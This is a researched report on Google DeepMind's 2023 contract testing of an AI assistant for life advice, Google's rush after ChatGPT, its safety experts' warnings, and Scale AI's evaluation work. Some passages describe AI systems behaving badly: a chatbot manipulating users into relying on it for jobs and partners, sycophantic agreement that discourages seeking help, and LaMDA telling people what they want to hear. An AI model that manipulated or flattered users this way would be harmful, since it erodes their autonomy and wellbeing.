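# Nico Grant's report on Google DeepMind testing an AI assistant for life advice

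## What the New York Times reported in August 2023

On 16 August 2023 the New York Times reported that Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory, was testing an assistant that could give life advice. Nico Grant, who covered Google for the paper, wrote in *Google tests an AI assistant that offers life advice* (2023) that the laboratory had been testing generative AI, which produces text or other content on request, on at least 21 kinds of personal and professional task. These included guidance on personal problems and decisions, such as those about friendships, work or money. The contractor Scale AI supplied the testers. Grant contrasted the tests with a December 2022 presentation in which Google's safety experts had warned executives about people growing attached to chatbots and taking life advice from them. Google DeepMind responded that it had many such evaluations under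 way and that samples from them did not represent its product plans.

### Google after ChatGPT

OpenAI, a San Francisco company working with Microsoft, released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google already had a chatbot that could rival it, LaMDA, and Google researchers had invented the technology behind both. Within weeks Google's management had declared a "code red", Grant and Metz reported in the Times that December, drawing on an internal memo and an audio recording. Google moved staff from its research division, Trust and Safety and other departments to work on new AI prototypes and products, aiming for a conference in May.

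It is not clear who sounded the alarm. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) attributes it to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. But according to *Google’s search dominance made it complacent* (Meyer, 2023), Pichai had said someone else used the phrase, though he did not deny that the episode took place. Pichai later explained why Google had not launched a chatbot first: "It still had a lot of issues at that time."

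Google opened its chatbot Bard to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March 2023. *Try Bard and share your feedback* (Hsiao and Collins, 2023) called it an "early experiment" and warned that it could state false things with confidence. Sissie Hsiao, one of the two executives who signed the post, later told Wired that the company had wanted "quality over speed, but fast", as Quartz reported. Two Google employees who reviewed AI products had tried to stop a chatbot launch that March because they believed that it produced inaccurate and dangerous statements, the Times reported in *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution!*, but Google went ahead. Google renamed Bard Gemini in February 2024 (Hsiao, 2024, *Bard becomes Gemini*), and by May 2026 Gemini had 900 million regular users, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Google is starting to win the AI race*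 (2026).

Google created Google DeepMind on 20 April 2023, four months before Grant's story, by merging DeepMind, a London research company it had bought in 2014, with Brain, its AI group in Silicon Valley. In a note to staff that Google DeepMind (2023) published that day, the new laboratory's head, Demis Hassabis, wrote of building AI "safely and responsibly" and of the need to work with "greater speed".

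Grant had covered Google since early 2021, first for Bloomberg News and from 2022 for the Times. At Bloomberg he broke news of discrimination and sexual harassment allegations in Google's research division, according to the hiring announcement carried by Talking Biz News. He left the Times in April 2025 to "chase other dreams outside of journalism", as he wrote in a farewell post quoted by Roush (2025) in *NY Times biz reporter Grant departs*.

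### The tasks and the wedding prompt

Grant described three functions of the assistant besides life advice. An idea function made suggestions for a situation the user described. A tutoring function taught new skills or improved existing ones, such as those of a runner who wants to progress. A planning function drew up meal plans, workout plans and household budgets. The budgets came close to financial advice, which Google had said in March that Bard would not give.

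For life advice, the workers were checking how well the assistant handled "intimate questions about challenges in people's lives". Their instructions included a sample of what a user might ask. The imagined user's close friend, her former college roommate and bridesmaid, is having a destination wedding that winter. The user badly wants to go, but she has been looking for work for months and cannot afford the flight or hotel. She asks, "How do I tell her that I won't be able to come?"

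This is a mild case, since the user has already made her decision and mostly wants help with the wording, and nobody's health or safety is at stake. Still, there is no answer to look up, as there would be for a factual question. To write a usable reply, the assistant has to guess how the friend will take the news and whether the user is ashamed of being out of work. It might also ask whether she has to miss the wedding at all, since friends sometimes help with the cost. Asking that would start to influence her decision, whereas simply drafting a graceful apology would accept her account of the problem. Grant did not print the assistant's reply, so his readers could not tell which it did, or how well. TechRadar's *Google's rumored AI life coach could guide you through life’s challenges* similarly complained that the Times had quoted none of the experts on the quality of the answers.

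Many of the other tasks were office work and schoolwork. The assistant was to produce scientific, creative and professional writing, find patterns in text and extract data from it. It could also criticise an argument, explain a graph, and create quizzes and puzzles. One suggested prompt was to summarise an article, focusing on the abilities that people believe AI cannot match. Grant also recalled an earlier Times story about Genesis, a news-writing tool that Google had been pitching to newspaper executives, including the Times's own.

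Grant named about fifteen of the 21 or more tasks, counting each kind of writing and each kind of puzzle separately. He did not say what share of the testing concerned life advice. Life advice was in the headline because it was the most striking item, but it may have been a small part of the project.

### Where each claim came from

The claims in the article rest on different kinds of evidence, and Grant was fairly careful to mark which was which.

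| What Grant reported | What he based it on |
|---|---|
| At least 21 kinds of task, life advice among them | Documents and other materials that the Times reviewed |
| The workplace tasks, such as professional writing and data extraction | The same documents |
| The safety experts' warning of December 2022 | The slide deck, which the Times reviewed |
| Scale AI's teams, with more than 100 holders of doctorates | Two people with knowledge of the project, both anonymous |
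| The wedding prompt and the idea, tutoring and planning functions | No source stated |
| Google was still evaluating the tools and might never use them | No source stated |
| Samples of evaluation data do not represent product plans | A Google DeepMind spokesperson |
| The project showed urgency and a move away from caution | Grant's own reading |

The existence of the tests is the best supported claim, because it is based on documents that the spokesperson's statement did not dispute. The evidence for the staffing details is weaker. They depend on two people who lacked permission to speak publicly, and Scale AI did not immediately respond to Grant's request for comment. Grant did not give a specific source for the wedding prompt. The most likely source is a document, since Grant quoted the prompt at length and it reads like a passage from the workers' instructions.

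Grant wrote that the project was a sign of Google's hurry to get to the front of the field and of an "increasing willingness to trust AI systems with sensitive tasks". The hurry is easy to believe. The code red, the reassigned staff and the merger all suggest it, and Google's own executives talked about speed. The willingness is harder to establish from a test. Google might have run these evaluations because it took its experts' warning lightly and was preparing a launch, or because it took the warning seriously and wanted to know how bad the answers were. What Google did with the results would help show which was true, but in August 2023 there was nothing yet to report about that.

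The month before Grant's article, Shin (2023), in *Google quietly scraps an A.I. chatbot ‘interesting for Gen Z,’ report says*, summarised CNBC reporting that Google had dropped "Bubble Characters", a chatbot it had been developing for young users. The chatbot spoke in a cartoonish voice, asked users about themselves and gave relationship advice. Google's interest in personal advice was therefore older than Grant's article, which fits his view that the company had become more willing to try sensitive things. But Google had also abandoned at least one such product before release, so his statement that the tools might never reach the public was more than a formality.

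### How other outlets retold it

Most readers who didn't subscribe to the Times got the story from other outlets. Some newspapers and sites reprinted Grant's text in full, sometimes under a different headline. Firstpost's *Would you take life advice from AI?* (2023) added "Google thinks so" after that question, but nobody at Google expressed that opinion in the article.

The rewritten versions changed more. Grant had counted the kinds of task that one technology might perform. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind reportedly developing at least 21 new generative AI features* (2023), published the same day, described them as features under development. NDTV's *Google Is Developing An AI Assistant That Offers Life Advice* (2023) called them "21 different tools", and The Daily Beast's *Google Wants to Build an AI to Give You Life Advice* called them "at least 21 bots". The difference matters for judging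 Google's intentions, because one would expect a list of 21 tasks from a laboratory checking the range of a general assistant, whereas 21 bots would be a product line.

Other outlets similarly enlarged Scale AI's role. Grant called it a contractor whose workers tested the capabilities. The Daily Beast called it Google's partner in developing the bots. SiliconANGLE also described a partnership on "the development effort", though it mentioned the testing teams and kept the point that a launch was uncertain. TechRadar joined two halves of Grant's sentence with an ellipsis, which made it appear that 100 experts with doctorates were assessing the answers. Grant had written of more than 100 such experts and, in addition, an even larger number of workers who did the assessing. TechRadar also presumed that the experts included mental health professionals, but Grant had said only that their doctorates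 were in "different fields".

Grant described a tutoring function that taught people skills, such as running. NDTV reversed this detail, reporting that the chatbot was learning new skills, including running.

SlashGear's *Bard As A Life Coach Is Google's Worst AI Idea So Far* and The Peak's *Google is turning Bard into a life coach* tied the tests to Bard, the chatbot that Google already offered. Grant had mentioned Bard as an example of the technology and as a product with limits on the advice it could give, but he had not said that the new abilities were meant for it. The guess was reasonable, since Bard was the obvious place for the new abilities, and TechRadar observed that it could already do much of what Grant described. Google's launch post had suggested asking Bard for tips on reading more books in a year. TechRadar noted that the attention to intimate questions was new.

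None of these outlets added its own evidence about the tests. Every version of the story that week relied on Grant's documents and his two anonymous sources.

### What an outside expert made of it

For Fortune's version of the story, *Google's A.I. is about to breach a new frontier*, Confino (2023) interviewed Dan Wang, a professor of management at Columbia Business School who studies AI and social media. Wang called the effort a "significant departure" from familiar chatbots, which he described as "deterministic", built to give a precise answer. People with a personal problem, he said, often want a real conversation. A chatbot for that purpose would need "voice flexibility", the ability to notice whether someone wanted practical advice, wanted to open up or just wanted to complain about the day. Confino noted that misjudging this could quickly spoil the conversation.

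"Deterministic" is imprecise here. In computing, a deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input, but Hsiao and Collins had explained that Bard did not always choose the most likely next word, because the results would be dull. This doesn't affect Wang's point about what people want from a conversation. His contrast with existing chatbots is weaker, because it depends on how Fortune framed the news. Confino had written that Google was planning a chatbot "dedicated to providing life advice", but Grant had described an assistant that would also make quizzes and explain graphs, which is much closer to the general chatbots of the time.

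Wang also distinguished empathy from "perceived empathy, from the human's perspective". A user may feel understood by a program whether or not it understands them, and that feeling is enough to make the advice persuasive. Confino pointed to similar work at other companies. The start-up Inflection AI had designed its chatbot Pi above all to be good at conversation, and Apple was developing a health-coaching app. An eating-disorder organisation had already shut down its AI-powered helpline after it gave people poor advice.

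Wang expected research to reveal more downsides, as it had with social media, but he did not conclude that Google should stop. He told Confino that the benefits and harms of such a chatbot were hard to foresee without rigorous testing. By that standard, Google had to do the work Grant uncovered before it could responsibly decide anything, provided the tests looked for the harms its safety experts had named as well as for good answers.

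## Why Google's safety experts had warned about life advice from chatbots

Besides warning of emotional attachment, Google's safety experts said in the December 2022 presentation that users who took life advice from AI could experience "diminished health and well-being" and a "loss of agency", according to the text of Grant's article that Firstpost reprinted. Some users who grew too dependent on the technology could come to think it was sentient. The experts also expected economic harm, such as the "deskilling of creative writers". The article covers these warnings in only a few lines and does not report what evidence the experts gave or how likely they thought any of these harms were.

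Diminished health and loss of agency are different harms. A chatbot that persuades someone to stop taking a medicine harms them through bad advice, but people can lose agency even when the advice is good. Someone who consults a chatbot about every quarrel and job offer might make better choices and still lose the habit of deciding for themselves. Improving the chatbot would reduce the danger to health, but it might make the loss of agency worse, since people have more reason to rely on an adviser that is usually right. The experts' warning therefore also applies to chatbots more reliable than those of 2022.

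Time (2026) gave a recent version of the argument about agency. Steven Shaw, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, told the magazine that using AI for structured tasks like coding can be sensible, but that some things in life have "no right answer" and people can only decide them for themselves. The article also cited a 2012 fable about an earring that whispers better advice than its wearer could have thought of. Its wearers live unusually happy lives. Anyone who still wouldn't wear it must think loss of agency is bad apart from its results. Others will say that the purpose of advice is a happy life, and on that view the experts' second phrase, "loss of agency," adds little to the first.

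### Where the wording may have come from

The experts may have taken their terms from a list of harms published two months earlier. *Sociotechnical Harms* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and sorted the harms in them into five groups. The researchers, mostly from Google, wanted product teams with little background in the subject to be able to use the list. It has headings for "loss of agency" and "diminished health and well-being", and includes "deskilling" as an example of technological unemployment.

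No source confirms the borrowing, but three matches in so few quoted words would be a surprising coincidence. If the guess is right, the phrases have more specific meanings than they appear to. Shelby and colleagues listed loss of autonomy and algorithmic profiling under loss of agency, and behavioural manipulation and emotional and physical harm under diminished health. But the experts would then have been applying a general checklist for algorithms to chatbots, and their phrases would be predictions not based on observed cases.

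### From trust to dependence

According to Grant's account of the slides, the experts argued that people become attached to a chatbot and dependent on it, and that their health or agency then suffers. Grant doesn't explain how the first leads to the second. Research that Google and DeepMind had already published suggests the steps in between, though nobody has shown that the experts reasoned this way.

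The risk begins when users trust a chatbot as they would a person. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, a 2021 DeepMind paper, includes an invented exchange in which an anxious user wonders about therapy and the chatbot claims to be a fully qualified therapist. People tend to assume that software that writes like a person also has a person's empathy and reasoning, even when they know it is a machine. An "AI" label would therefore not necessarily stop them from making that assumption.

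Users who trust a chatbot then tell it more about themselves. *LaMDA* (2022), Google's paper on its chatbot, noted that when a chat system seems to confide in users, they tend to confide in return. Asking for life advice also encourages disclosure, because a chatbot can't say much about a friendship without knowing the details. The more the user has told the chatbot, the better its advice fits, and the more tedious it becomes to explain everything again to somebody else. The chatbot is also available at any hour, however often the user returns to the same subject.

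Google had crowdworkers, people paid for small online tasks, rate LaMDA's responses against a list of safety objectives. It admitted in *LaMDA* that this approach did not capture long-term effects of repeated use, such as "developing a dependency relation". Dependence builds up over weeks or months, though each response along the way might be harmless.

Finally, the chatbot replaces the user's own judgment and other people's advice. The 2021 paper warned of users "yielding effective control" to a chatbot they trusted blindly, but it also called for more analysis of how likely this was. This step is the weakest because plenty of people consult advice columns or strangers on the internet without giving up control of their lives, and a person with nobody to confide in has no human advice to lose. But the experts did not have to believe that most users would become dependent. Google's products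 reach so many people that even a small share would be a large number, and lonely people would probably be overrepresented in that group.

Grant's account of the slides covers only the attachment, the dependence and the resulting harms. The steps involving trust, disclosure and displaced judgment are a reconstruction.

### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

The warning about sentience had a precedent inside Google. On 11 June 2022 the Washington Post reported that Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who had been testing LaMDA, believed it was sentient. Google rejected the claim and fired him the next month.

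In analysing the language of the Post's story, *Deanthropomorphising NLP* (2022) quotes a line that suggests how hard such a belief is to correct. When the Post's reporter asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it said no. Lemoine said LaMDA had been telling her what she wanted to hear. That may well be true, but it would equally explain the answers that had convinced him.

Google's researchers already had reason to distrust LaMDA's statements about itself. *LaMDA* describes an experiment in which they began conversations with a greeting that introduced the chatbot as Mount Everest. Crowdworkers judged 91 per cent of its messages consistent with that role. If a single greeting can lead a chatbot to adopt a false identity, its statements about its feelings are poor evidence that it has feelings.

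Lemoine understood the technology far better than most users would, so his case made the experts' concern more credible. But it doesn't fit their warning exactly, because by Grant's account they expected the belief to arise in users who had become too dependent, and the Post's line doesn't show that Lemoine depended on LaMDA.

### Meena, Bard and the reviewers

Google had been cautious with chatbots for years. It announced one called Meena in 2020 but considered it too risky to release, according to three people with knowledge of the process cited in *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, an April 2023 Times article reprinted by Communications Today. By January 2023, Google had offered LaMDA, which came later, to only a small number of people.

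The same article said that a team under Jen Gennai, the director of Google's Responsible Innovation group, had documented that chatbots could produce false information, hurt users who became emotionally attached to them and enable "tech-facilitated violence" through mass harassment online. Shelby and colleagues also have a heading for technology-facilitated violence, so Gennai's team may have used their list. The team may also have contributed to the December 2022 presentation, but Grant credited that only to the company's AI safety experts.

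After ChatGPT's release, Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, met the executives who reviewed the company's advanced technology and told them to fast-track AI projects. Gennai, who was there, recalled the message as "This is the company priority". In December she told her own group that some compromises might be necessary, according to Bloomberg's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). Products would still have to meet the full standard for child safety, but on "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias, a score of 80 or 85 per cent might be enough for a launch. Bloomberg reported no score for emotional dependence.

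When Google asked employees to try Bard before the launch, one found that its suggestions for landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and another thought its answers on scuba diving were likely to cause serious injury or death. In February, an employee posted a message calling Bard "worse than useless" and asking the company not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message.

The two reviewers who tried to stop the launch in March were on Gennai's team. They recommended in their risk evaluation that Google block it, but Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks, according to two people familiar with the process. Gennai disputed this. She told the Times that the reviewers were not supposed to say whether Bard should proceed, because it was an experiment, and that she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions, and actually added more risks and harms".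 In a statement to Bloomberg, she said that the decision wasn't hers alone and that she had passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited experimental launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

The two sides disagree about whether Gennai softened the document, and an outsider can't settle that without the drafts. Her explanation confirms that the reviewers had no say over whether to launch. This suggests that Google's safety experts, who gave the December warning, could describe a risk to executives but not stop a product. But the March dispute was about inaccurate and dangerous statements, and neither newspaper reported that the reviewers had objected to emotional attachment.

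When Google launched Bard, it barred the chatbot from giving medical, financial or legal advice, and Bard offered mental health resources to users who said they were in distress. These limits cover subjects on which people normally consult a licensed professional and a wrong answer can do obvious damage. They do not cover questions about a friendship or a change of career. They also do little to prevent dependence, since a user can come to rely on a chatbot without asking it a medical question.

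### Another presentation from the same weeks

In January 2023, Grant described an earlier Google presentation in an article that Khaleej Times reprinted. The slides covered plans for more than 20 new products and a version of Google's search engine with chatbot features, and listed copyright, privacy and antitrust as the technology's primary risks. Google would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take and let teams developing AI conduct some of their own reviews. It had also set up a fast-track process called "Green Lane" that pushed the employees who check that technology is fair and ethical to approve products more quickly.

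The plan prioritized accuracy, safety and the removal of misinformation for Google's search chatbot. For other products, Google would try to curb problems such as hate and misinformation but would not insist on preventing them.

The experts may have given this warning in the December 2022 presentation or in a different one. The slides mentioned a meeting of executives less than two weeks after ChatGPT's debut, which fits the timing, but Grant didn't say whether the two presentations were the same. If they were, the passage on life advice would have been part of a plan for moving faster, listed below three risks that mainly concern lawyers and regulators. If they weren't, the experts might have made their own presentation to get the executives' attention. Either way, Google was asking its reviewers to work faster at about the time its experts were describing a harm that takes months to appear.

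### What Google DeepMind published in 2024

In April 2024, sixteen months after the presentation, Google DeepMind researchers and outside colleagues published two papers that supplied much of the missing reasoning. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) identified trust and emotional attachment as the most likely early routes to harm from human-like assistants. Users who feel close to an assistant tell it things they would normally share only with a friend, partner or relative, and sympathetic replies encourage them to share more. Some may come to rely on it entirely for decisions. Gabriel and colleagues argued that this undermines a user's autonomy even if the developer never meant to influence anyone.

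They also explained why depending on a chatbot might be worse than depending on a person. A friend who gives selfish advice risks angering the other person or losing their respect, but an assistant faces no such risk. A sycophantic assistant that always agrees also gives users less reason to question their assumptions, and they may start to expect the same ease from other people. Users might feel guilty about neglecting an assistant that seems to have needs, which is one practical reason to worry about people believing that chatbots are sentient.

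Gabriel and colleagues called the longer-term harms, such as people withdrawing from human company, hypothetical, and wrote that these alone could not guide AI development. They thought emotional support and guidance from an AI could be valuable within limits, and noted that work was under way on assistants that could act as planners, tutors, brainstorming partners and relationship counsellors. Grant's article had listed similar functions eight months earlier, but Gabriel and colleagues did not say who was doing the work. They recommended that developers avoid designing assistants to create emotional dependence, test for such dependence, and learn from therapists, who combine friendliness with emotional distance.

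The other paper, *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), named "life advice tools" among the products starting to use generative AI. El-Sayed and colleagues distinguished rational persuasion, which relies on facts and sound reasons, from manipulation, which exploits biases or misrepresents information. Rational persuasion can still turn out badly, but in their view manipulation harms a person's autonomy whatever the outcome. In one of their examples, an AI manipulates people into relying on it more and more for important choices about jobs and partners. These people might lose track of their own circumstances, get worse at thinking them through and eventually stop wanting to. El-Sayed and colleagues called the decline in thinking "cognitive deskilling", and the experts had raised the same worry about creative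 writers.

Some of their other examples show how advice could damage someone's health or livelihood without sounding dangerous. In one, a chatbot persuades an anxious user to spend less time in public places, and the user eventually quits their job and runs into financial trouble. In another, a chatbot keeps agreeing with struggling users that nobody understands them, which discourages them from seeking professional help. A sympathetic friend might make either mistake, and someone rating the replies one at a time could easily approve all of them.

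Neither paper tested whether life advice from a chatbot causes these harms, so they clarify the experts' warning but don't confirm it. The concern has lasted. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of treating AI as human-like into five categories, including emotional risks and risks to human agency.

In *Before Google Was Blamed for the Suicide of a Teen Chatbot User*, Dupré later presented the persuasion paper as a warning that Google had failed to heed. The paper lists suicide among the possible physical harms. About four months after the paper appeared, Google agreed to pay $2.7 billion in a licensing deal with Character.AI, whose chatbots play friends, lovers and fictional characters. The deal also brought back Character.AI's founders, who had earlier built a chatbot at Google that the company refused to release over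 safety concerns. Google would not tell Dupré whether its leaders had known about the paper. It said that the two companies were separate and that it had taken "a cautious and responsible approach" to its own AI products.

Google publicised the work on assistants. In March 2025 it published an interview, Google Workspace's *Thinking through the ethics of AI assistants with Iason Gabriel* (2025), which opened with a list of the company's new products that could act on a user's behalf.

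## Google DeepMind's reply and the contract testing behind it

A Google DeepMind spokesperson answered Grant in three sentences, which Firstpost reprinted in full. The spokesperson said Google had long worked with a variety of partners to evaluate its research and products, and called this "a critical step in building safe and helpful technology". The spokesperson added that many such evaluations were going on at any time and that "isolated samples of evaluation data are not representative of our product road map."

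The spokesperson did not deny that Google was testing life advice. The remarks Grant quoted did not address the safety experts' warning about attachment and loss of agency.

### The case for testing

Outside evaluation is hard to object to in itself. A program can check whether a chatbot has a date right, but in 2023 a person had to read a reply about a friendship to judge whether it was any good. Google's engineers were not the ideal people to do that alone, since they had built the model and weren't necessarily experts on subjects like grief or debt. The safety experts' prediction that users' health could suffer also needed testing, and the obvious way to find out how often the model gave harmful advice was to ask it for advice.

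Google probably had many evaluations under way. Before Bard's release, Pichai asked employees to spend two to four hours each improving it. Fortune (2023) reported in July that contract raters were assessing high-stakes topics for Google's AI products. One example in their instructions dealt with evidence about the right dosage of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. Google had barred Bard from giving medical advice four months earlier, so its test material could evidently include subjects it didn't want the chatbot to advise on. Raters may even have needed to see medical answers to check whether the restrictions worked.

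Google's defenders could also argue, though the spokesperson did not, that people will ask a chatbot for advice whether or not its developer wants them to. Refusing to answer can hurt someone who has just confided that they are out of work and about to disappoint a close friend. A developer that has never tested such questions won't know how well its chatbot answers or refuses them. On this view, releasing Bard without running the tests would have been irresponsible.

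This is a strong argument for testing life advice, but it doesn't settle why Google was testing it. Grant wrote that the workers received the wedding question as an example of an "ideal prompt" that a user could one day ask. Someone looking mainly for dangers would probably choose a harder case, such as a user who wants to leave a violent partner or stop taking a medicine. An "ideal" prompt sounds more like a request that the developer hopes to serve well. But the wedding question may just have been ideal as a model for the workers to copy, because it is detailed and realistic. Grant also didn't make clear whether the word "ideal" was his own or came from the instructions.

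### How the contract work is done

Scale AI made most of its money by selling AI companies access to people with specialised knowledge, such as historians and scientists, some with doctorates. *Google, Scale AI’s largest customer, plans split after Meta deal* (2025), a Reuters report carried by Ada Derana, put the price of one annotation at up to $100. An annotation can be a label, a score or a written answer.

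Nobody has published the full instructions for the project Grant described. The steps below show how such work generally goes, using the wedding prompt only as an example.

1. An expert writes a prompt or receives one from the client. The wedding prompt gives the model a close friendship, a long job search and an unaffordable trip to deal with.
2. The model answers, sometimes more than once so that workers can compare the versions.
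3. Raters score each answer. A warm apology that never mentions the job search might do well on tone but badly on honesty. A rater may also rewrite the answer to show what a better one would look like.
4. Scale AI checks the work and sends the prompts, answers, scores and rewrites to the client.

The experts with doctorates may have written the prompts while the larger group of workers scored the answers, but Grant didn't explain how they divided the work.

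The scores depend heavily on the instructions. Some of the contract raters in Fortune's July article worried that they were approving inaccurate answers. Google replied that these workers may have been rating tone, presentation or other qualities rather than accuracy. This is a sensible way to organise the work, but a high score then reflects only the qualities the rater was asked to judge. If nobody asks raters whether an answer would leave the user more able to decide for herself, the scores won't measure loss of agency.

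### Evaluation or training?

The spokesperson called the material "evaluation data", meaning prompts, answers and ratings that measure how well a model performs. Training data, by contrast, changes how the model behaves. Grant wrote that workers were testing the assistant's abilities, but he also wrote that one suggested prompt, a request to summarise an article about human capabilities, was there "to help train" the assistant. He may have been using "train" loosely.

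The same work can be used to evaluate a model or to train it. Suppose a rater gives one reply to the wedding prompt two points out of five and another reply four. Google could average those scores with thousands of others to measure how good the model is at life advice, which is evaluation. It could also use them in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce more of the answers that score well. If the rater has rewritten the weaker reply, the model can be trained to imitate the new version, a method known as supervised fine-tuning. Google uses both methods to bring its models into line with its safety policies, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). The rater might never learn how the client used the work.

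Developers have a reason to keep evaluation and training separate, because a model that has trained on its own test will get an inflated score. A careful laboratory therefore reserves some prompts for measurement only. But evaluation can still shape the model, because a developer who sees poor life-advice scores can commission new training examples on life advice and test again.

Scale AI later distinguished sharply between evaluating a model and training it. Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, disputed the distinction. Google's own explanation in July 2023 fell between these positions. The company said that its raters used a sliding scale "to get more precise feedback to improve these models", but that the ratings did not directly affect what the models produced. Both statements can be true, because feedback can improve a model indirectly. Still, "evaluation"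 sounds more reassuring than it should, because if the purpose was to make the assistant better at life advice, the tests were part of developing that ability as well as checking it.

Google's spending suggests the same. Reuters' sources said Google bought human-labelled training data from Scale AI that was crucial for the models behind Gemini. They were describing the whole relationship in 2024 and 2025, so their account can't establish what happened to any particular prompt in 2023.

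### What emerged about Scale AI's work on Bard

In 2025, more details emerged about Scale AI's 2023 work on Bard under the name "Bulba". That work may have overlapped with the project in Grant's article, since the contractor, client and year were the same, but no source has connected them.

Workers on Bulba compared 1,729 rewritten answers with ChatGPT's. Google had already faced allegations, in the spring of 2023, that it trained Bard on conversations with ChatGPT. Jacob Devlin, a Google researcher who moved to OpenAI, had worried that using such data would make Bard's answers too similar to ChatGPT's. International Business Times UK's *Did Bard use ChatGPT data for training?* reported that Google denied the allegation outright.

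Comparing answers with a competitor's is ordinary evaluation and doesn't contradict Google's denial. But rewriting them goes further. If a worker improves an answer until it beats ChatGPT's, and the developer trains on the improved version, ChatGPT has influenced the result even though none of its text was used. Whether that counts as training on a rival's data depends on where one draws the line, which Scale AI and Guzdial disagreed about.

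The allegations about Scale AI's "Bulba Experts" programme were more damaging. Scale AI was supposed to staff it with authorities in relevant fields to help train Google's AI. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarised internal documents, obtained by Inc. magazine, that covered March 2023 to April 2024. The documents described contributors "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes". Supervisors were advised to run submissions through ZeroGPT, a tool meant to detect ChatGPT's writing. According to former contractors, many spammers still got paid, and some whom Scale AI caught came back by disguising their location.

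A former manager who had reviewed contributors' work told Inc. that clients required certain degrees for some projects, but that "there were no verification checks". The manager also said that Scale AI had once "dumped 800 spammers" into the team. Scale AI rejected the story as full of inaccuracies. A spokesperson said the company had safeguards to catch and remove spam before customers received any work.

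Both accounts could be partly true. Memos about catching spam are evidence that there was spam and that somebody was trying to catch it. Neither the former contractors nor Scale AI gave a figure for how much got through, which is what matters for Google.

casilli.fr's *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, a researcher's commentary, cited another investigation, by the outlet Africa Uncensored, into the hiring of highly qualified people as "AI tutors". Thousands of them reportedly sat idle for months while others did the work for minimal wages. If that also happened on Google's projects, the number of people with doctorates on the books would reveal little about who judged the answers.

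These allegations weaken the spokesperson's best point, because outside evaluation is a step towards safe technology only if the evaluators are competent and paying attention. Credentials probably matter less for the wedding prompt than for a question about drug dosages, since many people without a doctorate know how to apologise to a friend. But a rater who pastes in ChatGPT's opinion doesn't provide the human judgment they were hired for.

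### Google's plan to leave Scale AI

Google's relationship with Scale AI ran into trouble in June 2025 for a different reason. Meta, one of Google's main competitors, bought 49 per cent of Scale AI for around $15 billion, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). The stake carried no voting rights, but Scale AI's founder, Alexandr Wang, left to work on Meta's AI.

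Google was Scale AI's largest customer. It had spent about $150 million there in 2024, roughly a sixth of Scale AI's revenue, and had planned to spend about $200 million in 2025. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Google now intended to cut ties. It was trying to move all its key contracts elsewhere and had spoken to several of Scale AI's competitors that week. Three of the sources said Google had been trying for over a year to spread the work among more suppliers. Google declined to comment.

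In July, Scale AI laid off 200 employees, about 14 per cent of its staff. Fortune (2025) reported that its interim chief, Jason Droege, told the remaining staff he hoped to "win back customers that have slowed down work with us". In September, he told an audience in Washington that the company had grown every month since the Meta deal, according to Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025). He described its data business as "very, very large", but said Scale AI was moving into applications and services, especially for governments.

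That shift continued. In July 2026 Scale AI chose Francis deSouza, a former chief operating officer of Google Cloud, as its next chief executive. Dina (2026) wrote in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO* that the company's applications business was on course to overtake its data business within 18 months.

Google may not have left completely. In December 2026, Scale AI cut dozens of jobs from the team that helps AI laboratories refine and evaluate their models. In *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*, Faisal (2026) named OpenAI and Google among the laboratories the team served, and wrote that several longtime clients had "paused" their business after the Meta deal. Neither company has explained Google's inclusion. Google may have returned or kept some smaller contracts, or Faisal may have been describing the team's past customers.

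Reuters' sources said the reason for the planned split was that AI companies competing with Meta feared Scale AI's work could expose their research priorities and road map. Customers often shared proprietary data and prototype products with Scale AI. If a rival could work out a company's plans from its contract testing, the testing must reveal something about them, which bears directly on what the spokesperson told Grant.

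The spokesperson's statement could still be true. Unlike an outsider with a few prompts, a contractor that handles a client's work for years can see which subjects are getting more money and which prototypes keep coming back. At $100 per annotation, Google's 2024 spending would have bought 1.5 million annotations, so a handful could easily mislead. Grant's documents covered many kinds of task, but he did not report which ones Google cared about most.

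### From tests to products

The spokesperson also said "not representative" rather than "not planned", which left open the possibility that some of the functions Grant listed were on the road map. Google's actions before and after August 2023 give a rough idea of how much the tests revealed about its plans.

Bubble Characters, a relationship-advice chatbot that Google dropped, is a good example in the company's favour. An internal description called it "the next generation of human-level conversation", but Shin reported that the company "deprioritized" it while reorganising its Assistant team to focus on Bard. Senator Michael Bennet had written to Pichai and other executives about the danger of AI to children, but it was unclear whether concern for children influenced the decision.

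However, Google had moved its effort to a general chatbot that could already do much of what Grant described, as TechRadar observed. Google therefore still offered answers to personal questions after giving up a separate product for relationship advice.

There was also a commercial case for specialised assistants. In its August story about the tests, Fortune (2023) noted that Casetext, a legal AI tool, had just sold for $650 million, and that investors valued Jasper, a tool for marketers, at more than $1.5 billion. In late 2025, Google opened a public preview of a specialised AI health coach, which covers similar ground to the workout plans and running advice in Grant's article.

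Google said that it had drawn on more than 100,000 hours of human evaluation for the coach, by generalists and experts in fitness, family medicine, sleep and behavioural science. Google's *Learn more about the research behind the new personal health coach* lists the qualities evaluated: safety, helpfulness, accuracy, relevance and personalisation. It does not list dependence, though Google may count that under safety. The evaluation work supports the claim that evaluation is part of building a responsible product. It also shows that evaluation can be closely tied to product development, although no source traces the coach back to the 2023 tests.

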